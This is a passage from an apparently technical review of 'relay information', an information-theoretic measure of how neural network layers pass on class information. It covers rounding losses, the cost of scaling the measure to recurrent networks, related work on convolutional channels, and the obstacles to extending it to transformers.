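The loss can affect an entire layer. Suppose one unit's activity is the sum of two terms: 0.6 for a bright block or −0.6 for a dark one, and 0.3 for a large block or −0.3 for a small one. A second unit holds only the ±0.6 brightness term. An output unit that subtracts the second activity from the first always gives the correct size. But after rounding at zero, both hidden units show only the brightness, so the relay information about size is zero for the whole layer.

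The 2023 study rounded to two values, but the recurrent study doesn't state its rounding, so it is unclear how much this matters there. Comparing the relay information of all 12 units with the information between concept and answer would reveal the loss. Using four levels per unit would avoid the loss in both examples, but 12 such units have almost 17 million possible codewords. An LSTM raises a similar difficulty. Its next state depends on both the cell state and the unit's output, so a table with one number per unit may leave out information held in one of them.

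Counting codewords becomes unreliable not far above 12 units, so scaling is a problem even for quite ordinary recurrent networks. Hintze and colleagues foresee a serious obstacle only in scaling to extremely large networks.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The only other published application of relay information appears to be by Sardar and colleagues, who used the ordinary digit network. They found that dropout spread the information about each numeral over more units. Networks with less spread were more resistant to adversarial images, which have small pixel changes chosen to cause mistakes. However, the correlation pools networks trained at all dropout rates, and high rates both increased the spread and reduced the resistance, so dropout itself may account for some of the relation.

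Nobody appears to have applied relay information to convolutional networks or transformers. The closest work on convolutional networks is *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026). In a convolutional network, a channel is the set of outputs from one filter applied at many positions in the image. The study separately measures how much information a channel carries about the task and how much the other channels in its layer overlap with it. It represents the task by the margin between the network's output for the correct class and its highest output for any other class.

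In three networks trained on CIFAR-100, a channel's information about the task was almost unrelated to how strongly it captured variation in its input. The average rank correlation within layers was 0.01, though in two of the networks it had been about 0.7 before training. Measures of input capture and overlap were more reliable than task information for predicting which channels the researchers could remove. In one network, the size of a channel's weights was the best single predictor.

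Relay information combines the two properties by counting only the class information that the rest of the layer cannot supply. Safaai and colleagues instead measure the overlap in signals of any kind, averaged over pairs of channels. Their measure would miss a channel that can be replaced only by several others together.

*Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) selects groups of units by how well they keep a layer's states distinguishable, without using labels. Keeping these groups preserved performance better than keeping random groups of the same size. This work, too, covers dense layers and leaves convolutional networks and transformers to future work.

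Transformers and many convolutional networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Class information can therefore bypass the layer, just as later inputs can bypass an early recurrent state. Extending relay information to these networks would require measuring the sum after each residual connection, as well as a faster search. In a transformer, that sum is a long vector for every position in the text, and later layers can draw on many positions, so the relay set and the remainder would together have to include the vectors at all of those positions.
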